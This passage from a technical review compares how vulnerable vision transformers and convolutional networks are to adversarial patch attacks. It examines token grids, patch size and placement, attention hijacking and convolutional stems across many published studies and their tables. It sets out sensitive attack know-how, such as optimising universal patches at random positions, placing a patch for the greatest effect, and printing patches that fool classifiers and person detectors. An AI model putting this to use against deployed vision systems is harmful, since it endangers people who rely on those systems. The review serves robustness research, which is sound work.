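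- At offsets 1 and 3, it contains (0, 1, 0, 1) and gives −2.

The average is zero, so the pattern that is best at one offset is useless overall. A real model computes hundreds of numbers from each cell, some with weights that vary more smoothly from pixel to pixel. Optimising over positions should favour patterns that act on those numbers, which change less when the attack patch moves.

The attack patch must also be larger, at least 2×16 − 1 = 31 pixels wide and high, to fill a whole cell at every offset. That is 961 pixels, or 1.9% of the image, nearly four times the area of a single cell. Even then, the attacker is guaranteed control of only one token, and which part of the pattern fills that cell still depends on the offset.

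Optimising an attack patch over many images does not by itself make it work in other positions. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) optimised an 81×81 patch in the top left corner of a robot's camera view, using six frames from one task. In that corner, it reduced the robot's success rate over 40 tasks from 97.65% to 0%. When they copied it to the other three corners, the robot still succeeded in 93.5 to 95.0% of trials, about as often as with random noise in the same places. Optimising a new patch in each corner brought success back to 0%. The corner positions were 143 pixels apart, one pixel short of nine steps on the 16-pixel grid where the model's image encoder applies attention. Moving the patch therefore changed both which grid cells it covered and its offset within them, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

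### A generator trained on random positions

Mingzhen Shao also averaged over positions, but trained a network to generate the patch instead of adjusting its pixels directly. This generator has five convolutional layers and turns random noise into a square of pixel values. Its last step, 0.5·tanh(x) + 0.5, keeps every value between 0 and 1. A second component pastes the square into a photograph at a random whole-pixel position, and the classifier under attack returns a probability for the attacker's target class. Training changes the generator's weights to raise the logarithm of that probability.

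Shao compares the design to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. But here the classifier is frozen and only the generator is trained.

Shao trained for 40 epochs in each setting and kept the best attack patch. The success rate is the percentage of correctly classified images that the model assigns to the chosen class after the attack. The success rates are below, along with the number of whole 16×16 cells each attack patch fills.

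| Attack patch | Share of image | Cells filled if aligned | Cells filled if off the grid in both directions | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 4.6 | 9 | 4 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64×64 | 8.2 | 16 | 9 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80×80 | 12.8 | 25 | 16 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

An attack patch that worked only when aligned would succeed at less than 0.5% of random positions. All six ViT rates are higher than that, so universal patches for transformers do not need alignment. At the 97.1% rate on ViT-B/16, the patch could fail completely at no more than about seven of the 256 offsets. Shao doesn't break the results down by offset, so the 69.6% for the 64×64 patch is harder to interpret. The patch might succeed about 70% of the time at every offset, or always at 178 offsets and never at the other 78.

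The 80×80 patch covers 25 times the area of one cell, and most of the extra area is probably needed for the patch to work on any photograph and produce a chosen class. The token grid is probably not the main reason, since Shao notes that Brown and colleagues needed about 10% of the image to deceive CNNs such as ResNet-50, which has no such grid.

It is unclear whether the generator helped, because Shao did not compare it with optimising pixels directly at random positions. *Vision Transformers* later optimised pixels this way with considerably larger attack patches and fooled all four of its ViTs to varying degrees, so a generator isn't necessary at that size.

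Shao also tested whether the 80×80 patches would still work when printed. With their brightness range halved, the patches kept more than 80% of their original success rate on ViT-B/16. Adding a constant to some colour channels had little effect. Two such changes lowered the success rate of a patch with a slightly reduced brightness range from 91.6% to 90.9% and 90.7%. Shao then printed patches on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, at various angles and distances. The paper includes example photographs that fooled ViT-B/16, but no success rate for these tests.

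### Why Swin-B was easier to fool

Swin-B was more vulnerable than ViT-B/16 at all three sizes, whereas Gu and colleagues had found Swin models about as robust as CNNs to attacks on single images. Shao linked the result to Swin's emphasis on low-level features but did not test this explanation.

Patch size is one possible reason. The single-image attacks used 16×16 patches, which are smaller than Swin's 28×28 attention windows. A 64×64 patch covers at least one whole window wherever it is placed, and a 48×48 patch does so at just over half of all positions. Restricting attention to windows may offer little protection once the attacker controls every token in one of them. Checking this would require testing universal patches smaller and larger than a window on the same Swin model.

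Swin's smaller cells may also make it easier for the attacker to average over offsets. With a token size of 4, there are only 16 offsets instead of 256, and one in 16 is aligned. The advantage may be smaller than you would expect from these numbers, because Swin later merges its tokens into groups that span 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and the attack patch's position relative to those coarser grids can matter too.

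The targeted goal is a less likely explanation, because *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also used a targeted attack and found a different order of vulnerability. Its generator turns an ordinary picture into an attack patch that still resembles the picture. With 64×64 patches at random positions, the reported success rates were 87.9% on ViT-B/16 and 19.6% on Swin-B. With 32×32 patches, Swin-B was slightly easier to fool, at 6.7% against 2.7% for ViT-B/16.

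The paper defines the success rate in one place as reaching the chosen class and in another as producing any wrong label. A second table appears to cover the same 64×64 attack on ViT-B/16, but gives 97.9% instead of 87.9% for random positions and 99.9% instead of 79.9% for the centre of the image. The study is therefore weak evidence that ViT-B/16 is the more vulnerable model, but it is a reason not to generalise from Shao's ranking.

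It also reports that patches fixed in the centre of the image succeed more often than patches at random positions, evidently for reasons other than grid alignment. On ViT-B/16, the success rate of a 32×32 patch was 96.7% in the centre, where the patch starts at pixel 96 and so aligns with the 16-pixel token grid, compared with 2.7% at random positions. But the rate also rose from 29.5% to 91.5% on DenseNet-121, a CNN without a token grid, and from 27.6% to 83.9% on ViT-B/32 with 64×64 patches, even though a central patch of that size is 16 pixels off the model's 32-pixel grid.

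### Four ViTs with the same token size

Pretraining could also explain Swin-B's vulnerability. Shao says only that the models were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they may have been trained on larger datasets first. *Vision Transformers* gives an idea of how much pretraining might matter by comparing four ViT-B checkpoints (published sets of trained weights), all with a token size of 16. Each was fine-tuned to separate pictures of people from other pictures. The fine-tuning left the embedding and the first eight of the twelve transformer blocks unchanged, so much of what the models had learned in pretraining remained.

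The paper describes its results as transfer from CNNs to ViTs. However, its methods section describes optimising patches separately for each ViT, so it seems to have transferred the attack method rather than finished patches. The patches started at 128×128 pixels, about a third of the image, and were optimised with random positions, rotations, changes of scale and simulated fabric creases. In the final test, they covered 30 to 60% of the image, again at random positions. An attack succeeded if the model failed to recognise a person.

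| Checkpoint | Pretraining according to the paper | Optimisation steps | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| vit-base-patch16-224-in21k | supervised, ImageNet-21k | 3,024 | 40.04 |
| dinov3-vitb16 | DINOv3 | 5,328 | 65.17 |
| vit-base-patch16-224 | supervised, ImageNet-1k | 4,015 | 66.40 |
| dino-vitb16 | self-supervised, ImageNet-1k | 3,039 | 99.97 |

Token size can't explain this spread of 60 percentage points, because it is the same in all four models. The number of steps can't explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates either, since those two attacks ran for almost equally long. Pretraining is the obvious remaining candidate, but the paper's more specific claim, that a larger dataset makes a model more robust, has weaker support. According to Google's description of vit-base-patch16-224, that checkpoint was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet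 with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the 1,000-class version. If so, the gap between 40% and 66% would reflect something other than the size of the pretraining dataset.

The DINOv3 result has a different problem. The success rate counts every missed person, including those the model would have missed without an attack. One table lists a recall of 68.58% for the fine-tuned DINOv3 model, so it missed 31% of people in clean images, but another lists a clean accuracy of 94.20%. If the recall figure applies to the images used in the attack, nearly half of the 65.17% success rate comes from people the model would have missed anyway. DINOv3 also differs from the original DINO in both architecture and training.

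Attack patches this large can also hide much of a person, regardless of the patches' content. The paper leaves a comparison with random noise of the same size to future work. Lu and colleagues did include such a control, and found that noise covering only 6.5% of the input lowered their robot's success rate from 97.65% to 81.45%.

Even so, the difference between the two extreme checkpoints is larger than the biggest gap between Swin-B and ViT-B/16 in Shao's table (53 points). The tasks and attacks differ too much to apply that difference directly to Shao's results, but Shao's ranking could come from training as easily as from windows or token size. Separating these causes would require training a Swin and a ViT with the same recipe and attacking both with universal patches.

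### Grid offsets in recent work

No study from 2026 seems to measure how a universal patch's success varies with its grid offset. *OmniPatch* (2026), which attacks transformers and CNNs that label every pixel of an image, reports results by patch area instead. On PIDNet-S, one of its CNNs, the accuracy score fell from 0.73 to 0.60 as the patch grew from 1.9% to 7.6% of the image.

The closest measurement concerns faint noise over the whole image rather than a patch. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) attacked three models that answer questions about images, then shifted the attacked images, wrapping pixels from one edge to the opposite edge. Most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but shifts of one or two token widths weakened it much less. In one example on LLaVA-1.5, a shift of three pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 pixels, exactly one token, did not.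 Because the photograph moves with the noise, this test isolates the effect of the grid better than moving a patch across a stationary photograph. It confirms that the offset still matters in recent models when an attacker has optimised for only one offset.

Some defences rely on this sensitivity. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) runs a model on several slightly shifted copies of an image and takes the median of the results, on the grounds that most shifts break the alignment between the attack and the token grid. This should be much less effective against a universal patch trained at random positions, because its training already covers all the offsets the shifts can produce.

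## Token size relative to attack size

Most of the single-image experiments so far used 16×16 attack patches on models with a token size of 16. Let s be the side of a square attack patch, which the attacker chooses, and P the token size, which the designer chooses. Changing either one alters the ratio s/P, but the consequences differ. If s grows from 16 to 32 in a 224×224 image, the attacker's share of the image rises from 0.5% to 2%. If P shrinks from 16 to 8, that share stays the same, but the model has four times as many tokens and computes each from a quarter as many pixels. Nearly all the published evidence comes from varying s, and such experiments can't show which P is safest.

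### Attacks smaller than a token

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, introduced an attack with an adjustable size, and Joshi, Akula and colleagues, in *A Few Adversarial Tokens Can Break Vision Transformers* (2023), extended it to more models. The attack divides the image into disjoint blocks of p×p pixels and scores each block b by the norm of its gradient:

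S(b) = √(Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|²), summed over the pixels i in block b

The attacker picks the K highest-scoring blocks and changes their pixels by any amount, following the gradient until the predicted label changes or the step limit is reached (100 steps in the 2021 version). The blocks can lie anywhere, so K = 5 usually means several small attack patches rather than one.

Both papers set K to 5 and tried block sides of 1, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. The robust accuracies from 2021 are percentages based on 300 images.

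| Model | No attack | 1×1 | 4×4 | 8×8 | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 88.7 | 71.1 | 55.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| DeiT | 85.7 | 78.4 | 68.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4 | 62.1 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 38.9 | 8.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 |

Against 1×1 and 4×4 blocks, DeiT is more robust than all three ResNets, and ViT is more robust than two of them. At 8×8, which is still too small to fill a cell, both transformers are less robust than every ResNet, though they trail Wide ResNet by only a few images.

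In 2023 Joshi and colleagues repeated the sweep with 10,000 images and more than 20 models. Transformers again matched or beat convolutional networks when the blocks were smaller than a token, and fell behind as the blocks approached 16×16. The exception was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which was also weak against the smaller blocks. Joshi and colleagues conclude that transformers can compensate for changes within a token.

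The sweep does not fully support that conclusion, because attacks with smaller blocks also change far fewer pixels. Five blocks contain 5, 80, 320 or 1,280 pixels, depending on their side length. The ResNets were attacked under the same limits, so the change in ranking is still informative, but DeiT's steep fall from 68.8% to 8.3% could come from the fourfold increase in pixels as much as from a fuller cell. Blocks can also share a cell, and four adjacent 8×8 blocks can fill one completely. Neither paper reports how often this happened.

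The corner attack by Lovisotto and colleagues avoids both the sharing and the multiple blocks because it places one square inside one cell. ViT-B classified 85.0% of the clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 50.1% with an 8×8 square, 22.3% with 10×10, 6.3% with 12×12 and 0.1% with the full 16×16. A 10×10 square covers only 39% of the cell, so any compensation inside a token is limited once the attack is strong. The test included no convolutional network, so it can't show whether a ResNet would have been more robust to the same squares.

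ResNets keep their advantage over DeiT even when the attack patch is larger than a token. Gu and colleagues enlarged the patch step by step, and DeiT had the higher fooling rate at every size until both families reached 100%. More recently, Kazoom and colleagues found on a dataset of German traffic signs that enlarging the patch from 32×32 to 64×64 raised the attack's success rate, particularly on larger models such as ViT-L/14.

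### The same pixels, packed or scattered

To separate the effect of the number of pixels from that of their arrangement, Joshi and colleagues compared an attack on one 16×16 block with an attack on 256 single pixels, chosen from anywhere in the image for their large gradients. ViT's robust accuracy was 59.5% against the block but only 25.4% against the scattered pixels. An attacker evidently doesn't need to control a whole token to make a transformer misclassify an image.

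Scattering the perturbed pixels helped the attacker on 21 of the 23 models in that comparison, including ResNet-50, where robust accuracy fell from 38.3% to 9.0%. Much of the benefit probably has nothing to do with tokens, because an attacker who can pick the 256 most sensitive pixels out of 50,176 has more freedom than one who must pick one block out of 196. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the block attack was weak in this version. In 2021, Joshi and colleagues measured a ViT's robust accuracy at 13.6% under a one-block attack and 6.0% under scattered pixels.

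Fu and colleagues controlled the arrangement more finely with Sparse Patch-Fool, a variant of their attack. The attacker may change k pixels within a chosen number of cells. The optimisation learns a score and a new value for each pixel, and at each step it applies only the k highest-scoring changes. The table below gives robust accuracies, in per cent, when k is 0.5% of the image, or about 251 pixels.

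| Cells available | Changed pixels per cell, on average | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 125 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 63 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 31 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 196 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

A patch attack differs from other attacks on a few pixels in that its pixels must be close together. Confining them all to one cell makes the attack about 24 percentage points less effective on ResNet-50, compared with 4 on DeiT-S. When the pixels are spread over the whole image, ResNet-50 is the more vulnerable model.

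Fu and colleagues also varied k within a single cell. One cell is 1/196 of the image, so changing 0.1% of the image's pixels, all within that cell, changes about 20% of the cell's pixels (0.1% × 196).

| Share of the cell changed (%) | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| 20 | 59.7 | 49.0 | 65.3 | 48.1 |
| 59 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 29.9 |
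| 78 | 16.6 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 25.1 |

DeiT-S falls behind ResNet-50 when the attacker can change somewhere between 20% and 59% of the cell, and linear interpolation puts the crossing at about half. DeiT-B is still ahead of ResNet-152 at 78% and falls behind only when the attacker can change the entire cell, scoring 19.0% against ResNet-152's 22.6%.

Fu and colleagues identify this density, the share of a cell that the attacker changes, as one of two factors that decide which family is more robust, but their results don't suggest a fixed threshold. When the attacker changes four cells instead of one, DeiT-S already falls behind ResNet-50 at a density between 15% and 20%. When 251 pixels are spread over more and more cells, the order changes between 6% and 12%. An attacker who reaches more cells needs to change less of each one. The total number of changed pixels also matters. With either two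 or four cells, the order changes when between 0.3% and 0.4% of the image is altered. But the total doesn't determine the order on its own either, because DeiT-S stays ahead at every total tested when the attacker can use all 196 cells.

### Limiting the strength of the change

The second factor Fu and colleagues name is attack strength. Mild Patch-Fool lets the attacker change every pixel in a cell, but by at most ε (the ℓ∞ limit). The robust accuracies (%) with one attacked cell are below.

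| Largest change per value | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| 16/255 | 60.6 | 43.7 |
| 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| no limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |

The ranking of DeiT-S and ResNet-50 flips between 32/255 and 128/255. An ℓ2 limit, which bounds the Euclidean size of the whole change, gives a similar result. At ε = 4, DeiT-S (22.8%) and ResNet-50 (24.2%) are nearly level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 size of 4 over the 768 values in a cell corresponds to a typical change of 4/√768 ≈ 0.14 per value, or about 37/255. With four attacked cells, the ranking flips earlier, between 16/255 and 32/255.

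Increasing the attack strength beyond 128/255, up to unlimited pixel values, barely lowers the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 but halves that of DeiT-S.

Other experiments contradict the result for faint changes. With a limit of about 8/255 on a single cell, Gu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny more vulnerable than ResNet-18, fooling it on 11.2% of images compared with 2.9%. Fu and colleagues found the opposite at 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 57.6% for DeiT-tiny and 45.3% for ResNet-18. In 2021, Joshi and colleagues tested faint changes to five cells and measured a robust accuracy of 6.3% for DeiT and 31.2% for ResNet-50, though their paper gives the limit as one grey level in one place and eight in another. With four cells at 8/255, Fu and colleagues again found the transformer more robust, at 28.3% for DeiT-S and 15.0% for ResNet-50.

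Differences in training are a likely reason the results differ. Gu and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with the same recipe. Joshi and colleagues used the best published weights they could find, and their ResNet-50 was about as accurate on clean images as their DeiT. Fu and colleagues used the official weights, with which ResNet-50 was 3.4 points less accurate than DeiT-S. A better-trained ResNet may resist faint changes better. The attacks also chose their cells differently. Gu and colleagues averaged over positions, while Fu and colleagues attacked ResNets where the gradient was large, which matters because ResNets are more sensitive to position than transformers. So the attack strength at which transformers become the weaker family probably depends on how the ResNets were trained. The evidence that the weaker family changes with density is somewhat stronger, because the same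 change appears in the 2021 block-size sweep, which used the better-trained ResNet-50.

### Changing the token size

A 32×32-pixel attack patch covers (32/224)² = 2.04% of a 224×224 image, whichever model is attacked. If the patch is aligned with a grid of P×P-pixel tokens, it fills (32/P)² of the (224/P)² cells, which is also 2.04% whatever the token size. If it is misaligned in both directions, it touches one more row and one more column of cells than when aligned, and completely fills one fewer of each.

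| Token size | Tokens | Filled if aligned | Touched off the grid | Filled off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49 | 1 (2.04%) | 4 (8.2%) | 0 |
| 16 | 196 | 4 (2.04%) | 9 (4.6%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 8 | 784 | 16 (2.04%) | 25 (3.2%) | 9 (1.1%) |

Whether smaller tokens should be safer depends on how much of a token the attacker must control. If controlling some of its pixels is enough, smaller tokens should be safer, because the attack patch touches a smaller share of them. If the attacker must control the whole token, smaller tokens should be more vulnerable, because an off-grid attack patch completely covers more of them. If the attacker can align the attack patch with the token grid, token size makes no difference by either measure.

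Larger tokens should help most when they are bigger than the attack patch. A 16×16 attack patch can fill a 16-pixel token but covers at most a quarter of a 32-pixel one. In a ViT-B with 16-pixel tokens, shrinking the attack patch from 16×16 to 8×8, so that it covered a quarter of a token instead of all of it, raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 50.1%. That gain may not carry over to a 16×16 patch on 32-pixel tokens, because the larger patch gives the attacker 768 values to optimise instead of 192.

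### What the counts leave out

Counting treats all tokens alike, but attention does not. Take the softmax formula for attention weights, and suppose that the attacker controls m of the N tokens and gives each of them the score z, while all other scores, including the class token's, are zero. The attacker's tokens receive half of the total weight when

m·eᶻ = N + 1 − m

For the aligned 32×32 attack patch, the attention score needed is 3.89 with 32-pixel tokens, 3.88 with 16-pixel tokens and 3.87 with 8-pixel tokens. The score is nearly the same because the patch covers 2.04% of the tokens at each size, assuming the attacker can raise the scores of all those tokens equally.

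If the attacker instead raises the score of only one token, that score has to reach ln 49 ≈ 3.9, ln 196 ≈ 5.3 or ln 784 ≈ 6.7. Each halving of the token size cuts one token's share of the total to a quarter, but the attacker can offset this by adding only ln 4 ≈ 1.4 to the token's score.

How easily an attacker can raise a token's attention score depends on the learned weights. In a simulation with random tokens, Lovisotto and colleagues let the attacker change each entry of one token by at most ε. They measured how large ε had to be for at least 95% of the tokens to give that token 99% of their attention. The required ε was smaller when the vectors were longer, when the query and key weights were larger, and when the tokens' average was further from zero. An average far from zero separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction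 from any key, so moving a key in that direction raises its score with every query.

Trained transformers appear to meet these conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the combined query and key weights, which is the most these weights can stretch a vector. In the first layer it was 175 for DeiT-B and 61 for ViT-B, compared with 0.8 before training. Token size does not determine these values, and two models with the same grid can differ greatly.

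Some evidence on the effect of token count comes from DETR, an object detector that runs a convolutional network first and then treats each position of its output as a token. Some versions of DETR double the resolution of that output, so the transformer receives at least 2,500 tokens instead of at least 625. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked both kinds with the same 64×64 patch on 100 images, aiming to draw attention to one chosen token. Detection quality, measured as mean average precision out of 100, fell from 53.0 to 21.0 on the standard ResNet-50 version and from 54.3 to 7.3 on the high-resolution one. On the ResNet-101 versions, it fell from 54.4 to 2.1 and from 56.7 to 4.2, respectively. With four times as many tokens, the ResNet-50 model was more vulnerable and the ResNet-101 model only slightly less so. The four detectors have separately trained weights, and their tokens overlap in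 the image, so the comparison is only loosely equivalent to changing P in a ViT.

### Tests on models with different token sizes

No published adversarial patch experiment on classifiers seems to vary token size while holding training fixed. Several studies include models with different token sizes, but those models always differ in some other way too.

Raising the input resolution makes each token cover less of the scene, as using smaller tokens does. Lovisotto and colleagues tested versions of ViT-B and DeiT-B that take 384×384 images and keep 16-pixel tokens. This gives 576 tokens, each covering as much of the scene as a 9.3-pixel token would at the usual resolution. They kept the attack patch at 16×16, so it also covered less of the scene and the ratio s/P stayed at 1. Under the attack aimed at the class token's attention, DeiT-B's robust accuracy rose from 13.1% at the lower resolution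 to 40.6% at the higher one, while ViT-B's rose only from 0.1% to 1.9%. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, and reducing the attack patch's share of the image protects some models much more than others.

In 2021, Joshi and colleagues let the attacker change three cells instead of one on their 384-pixel ViT, which kept the attacked share of the image at about 0.5%. Robust accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 13.6% for the 224-pixel ViT with one attacked cell. This resembles a fixed attack area on a model with smaller tokens, and suggests that an attacker can do more damage by controlling several small tokens than one large token. But the three cells didn't have to be adjacent, and they gave the attacker three times as many pixel values to choose.

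Comparisons involving 14-pixel tokens are also confounded by model size. In the 2023 tests by Joshi and colleagues, one 16×16 block reduced DeiT3-Huge, which has 14-pixel tokens, to 21.9%, while DeiT3-Large, with 16-pixel tokens, kept 55.3%. DeiT3-Small, also with 16-pixel tokens, scored 21.3%, so the gap between two models with the same token size was as large as the gap that might be attributed to the grid. *Attacks on multimodal models* (2024) used stickers of 32×32 and 64×64 pixels on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, where the model with smaller tokens is again the larger one. Stickers trained on ViT-B/16 had some success on ViT-L/14 despite its different grid. Pretraining is another confound, since the two supervised ViT-B checkpoints in *Vision Transformers* had identical token sizes but differed by 26 points.

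Results from other kinds of attack also can't establish how token size affects vulnerability to patches. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that ViTs with smaller tokens were more robust to adversarial spatial transformations, which move the image's contents instead of replacing pixels, but relied more on texture. The first finding might suggest that these models are safer against patches, and the second that a textured sticker would mislead them more easily.

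*FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a vision transformer that would suit a controlled test. It was trained with randomly varied token sizes, so one set of weights works at many sizes, and only the embedding weights have to be resized. Nobody seems to have published a patch attack on it. An experimenter could keep the photographs, the weights and the size of the attack patch fixed, optimise a new attack at each token size, and repeat this with the patch aligned and misaligned with the token grid. Because FlexiViT's clean accuracy also changes with token size, the fairest measure would be the fooling rate on images that it classifies correctly at every size tested.

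## Convolutional stems

Xiao and colleagues changed the first layer of the vision transformer to make training more stable, not to defend against attacks. Transformers were sensitive to the choice of optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training, and the researchers suspected that the single 16×16 convolution with a stride of 16 caused this. When they replaced it with a few small overlapping convolutions, the models trained faster and more reliably, and their accuracy on ImageNet rose by about one to two percentage points. The change also means that tokens no longer correspond to separate cells of the image, which affects what an adversarial patch can do.

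### From pixels to tokens

Call the block of pixels that one position depends on its view. Suppose that the positions in one layer have views v pixels wide and lie d pixels apart. A convolution with a window of width k and a stride of s then gives

new v = v + (k − 1)·d and new d = s·d

Starting from single pixels (v = 1, d = 1), the stem in the two smaller models works out as follows.

| Layer | Channels in the two models | Grid | View | Spacing |
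|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | 24 or 48 | 112×112 | 3×3 | 2 |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | 48 or 96 | 56×56 | 7×7 | 4 |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | 96 or 192 | 28×28 | 15×15 | 8 |
| 3×3 convolution, stride 2 | 192 or 384 | 14×14 | 31×31 | 16 |
| 1×1 convolution | 192 or 384 | 14×14 | 31×31 | 16 |

Each 3×3 convolution feeds into batch normalisation, which rescales the channels, and then a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Neither enlarges the receptive field in a trained model.

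An attack patch reaches every token whose view includes at least one of the patch's pixels. Along one direction, a view 31 pixels wide and a patch 16 pixels wide overlap in 31 + 16 − 1 = 46 relative positions. Since a new view starts every 16 pixels, the patch reaches 46/16 ≈ 2.9 tokens on average, and always either two or three. In two dimensions, it reaches four, six or nine tokens.

An attack patch usually reaches nine tokens. The first convolution needs a border of zeros around the image to shrink 224 positions to exactly 112. With the usual border of one pixel on each side, the tokens are centred on the corners of the old 16-pixel cells. The patch then reaches two columns of tokens if its left edge is on an old grid line or one pixel to the right of it, and three columns at the other 14 offsets. The same holds for rows, so of the 256 possible offsets, 196 give nine tokens, 56 give six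 and the remaining four give four.

The edges of the image are an exception. An attack patch in the bottom right corner reaches only one token, and that token also depends on 705 pixels of the photograph. A patch in the top left corner reaches four tokens and completely controls one of them, because the rest of that token's view lies outside the image. Lovisotto and colleagues put their attack patches in the top left corner, so repeating their test on a convolutional stem would miss much of the protection the stem might offer elsewhere.

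The larger models have six 3×3 convolutions, two of them with a stride of one. This widens each token's receptive field to 55×55 pixels but leaves the tokens 16 pixels apart. Away from the image edges, a 16×16 attack patch then reaches 16 to 25 tokens and supplies at most 8.5% of the pixels in any one token's receptive field.

### Who benefits from the overlap

The stem could help the defender because a small attack patch leaves every token away from the image's edges partly dependent on the photograph. To control such a token completely, the patch must be at least 31×31 pixels and in the right place. To do so at any offset, it must be at least 46×46, or 4.2% of the image, compared with 31×31 for a patchify stem.

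However, the share of pixels understates how much the attacker can influence a token. Along one direction, 3⁴ = 81 routes lead from pixels through the four convolutions to each token, and some pixels have more routes than others. An aligned attack patch supplies 41 of the 81 routes to one token and 40 of the 81 to the next. In two directions, that is about a quarter of the routes to each of four tokens. If the patch is shifted eight pixels off the old grid in both directions, it supplies 54 of the 81 routes to the middle token along each direction, or 44% of the routes in two directions, though it contains only 27% of the pixels that feed into that token. An attacker can therefore best concentrate the attack on one token by placing the patch halfway between the old grid lines, which used to be the weakest position.

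The attack patch's share of the routes, added up over all the tokens it reaches, equals one whole token at every offset away from the edges. By this count, the stem spreads the attacker's influence without reducing it. The count leaves out the ReLUs and treats all weights as equal, which they aren't in a trained network.

Spreading the influence over more tokens may even help the attacker. In the attention formula from the previous section, an attacker using one token out of 196 must raise its score to 5.3 to take half of the total weight. With four tokens, each needs a score of 3.9, and with nine, 3.0. But the attacker would have to raise all these scores together, and the outer tokens contain little of the attack patch.

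The closest measurement on a patchify stem is the random placement test by Gu and colleagues, in which the attack patch nearly always shared its tokens with the photograph. Sharing lowered the fooling rate on DeiT-small by about 14 percentage points, but it did not protect the model when Croce and Hein searched for the best patch position. But with a convolutional stem, even the best-placed small patch must share almost every token with the photograph.

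### Patch attacks on LeViT and XCiT

Gu and colleagues included one hybrid model, LeViT, which combines convolutional layers with self-attention blocks. They trained it in the same setting as their other models and found that its fooling rate was "somewhere between ViT and CNNs", as you would expect if early convolutions offered some protection. But LeViT was designed for fast inference and differs from DeiT in other ways, so this result can't be attributed to the stem alone.

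Attention still contributes to LeViT's weakness. Gu and colleagues tried a defence that divides all attention scores by a temperature greater than one before the softmax, which makes it harder for one token to dominate the average. This defence made both LeViT and DeiT more robust.

The evidence from XCiT-S is more exact but harder to attribute to the convolutional stem. Under Croce and Hein's position search, XCiT-S still classified 41 of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 12 for ResNet-50 and none for DeiT-S. They take this to mean that transformer-based models are not necessarily more vulnerable than CNNs. The practical difference is small, however, because all three models failed on nearly every image.

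XCiT differs from DeiT in at least two ways besides any difference in the stem. Each of its blocks contains two depth-wise convolutions, which filter every channel separately and mix neighbouring tokens. XCiT also computes its attention weights between pairs of channels, using all the tokens together, so no weight sets how much one token attends to another. An attacked token therefore can't make other tokens attend to it the way it can in DeiT. Croce and Hein count XCiT among the networks with disjoint tokens, although its public implementation appears to compute those tokens with overlapping convolutions. Even if it does, the experiment can't separate the effect of the stem from that of the blocks.

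XCiT's lead also disappears with adversarial training. The attack reduced the adversarially trained DeiT-S's accuracy from 66.4% to 21.4%, about a third of its original level. The adversarially trained XCiT-S fell from 72.8% to 18.7%, about a quarter. The two models came from different groups with different training recipes, which may matter as much as the architecture.

### The models called ConvViT

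One set of results, from Joshi and colleagues, seems to contradict the idea that convolutions help. They compared one 16×16 block with 256 scattered pixels on 23 models, including three that they call ConvViT. Two of those three had the lowest robust accuracy of all the models against the block. Some of the results, in per cent, are below.

| Model | No attack | One 16×16 block | 256 scattered pixels |
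|---|---|---|---|
| ConvViT-Base | 82.2 | 26.4 | 13.0 |
| ConvViT-Small | 81.3 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| ConvViT-Tiny | 73.5 | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| DeiT, distilled | 83.2 | 44.0 | 24.1 |
| DeiT3-Small | 81.5 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 38.3 | 9.0 |

It is not clear which models these are. For ConvViT, Joshi and colleagues cite the paper that introduced CvT, a transformer with built-in convolutions. But the name and the three sizes better fit the model that d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *ConViT*, and the clean accuracies are also close to that model's.

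ConViT cuts the image into non-overlapping cells. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that it embeds them "using a convolutional stem", but Xiao and colleagues call a convolution over non-overlapping cells a patchify stem. Because the cells don't overlap, an attack patch aligned with them still determines a whole token.

The convolution in ConViT's name refers to its attention. In the first ten of its twelve blocks, the weight that one token gives another is

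weight = (1 − g)·(weight from content) + g·(weight from position)

d'Ascoli and colleagues initialise the position-based attention weights so that each head attends to one particular neighbour, as in a convolution. The gate g, which sets the share of attention based on position, starts at about 0.73 and can change during training. While g stays at that value, a token that receives all of the content-based attention gets at most about 27% of the total by that route, which ought to limit an attacker.

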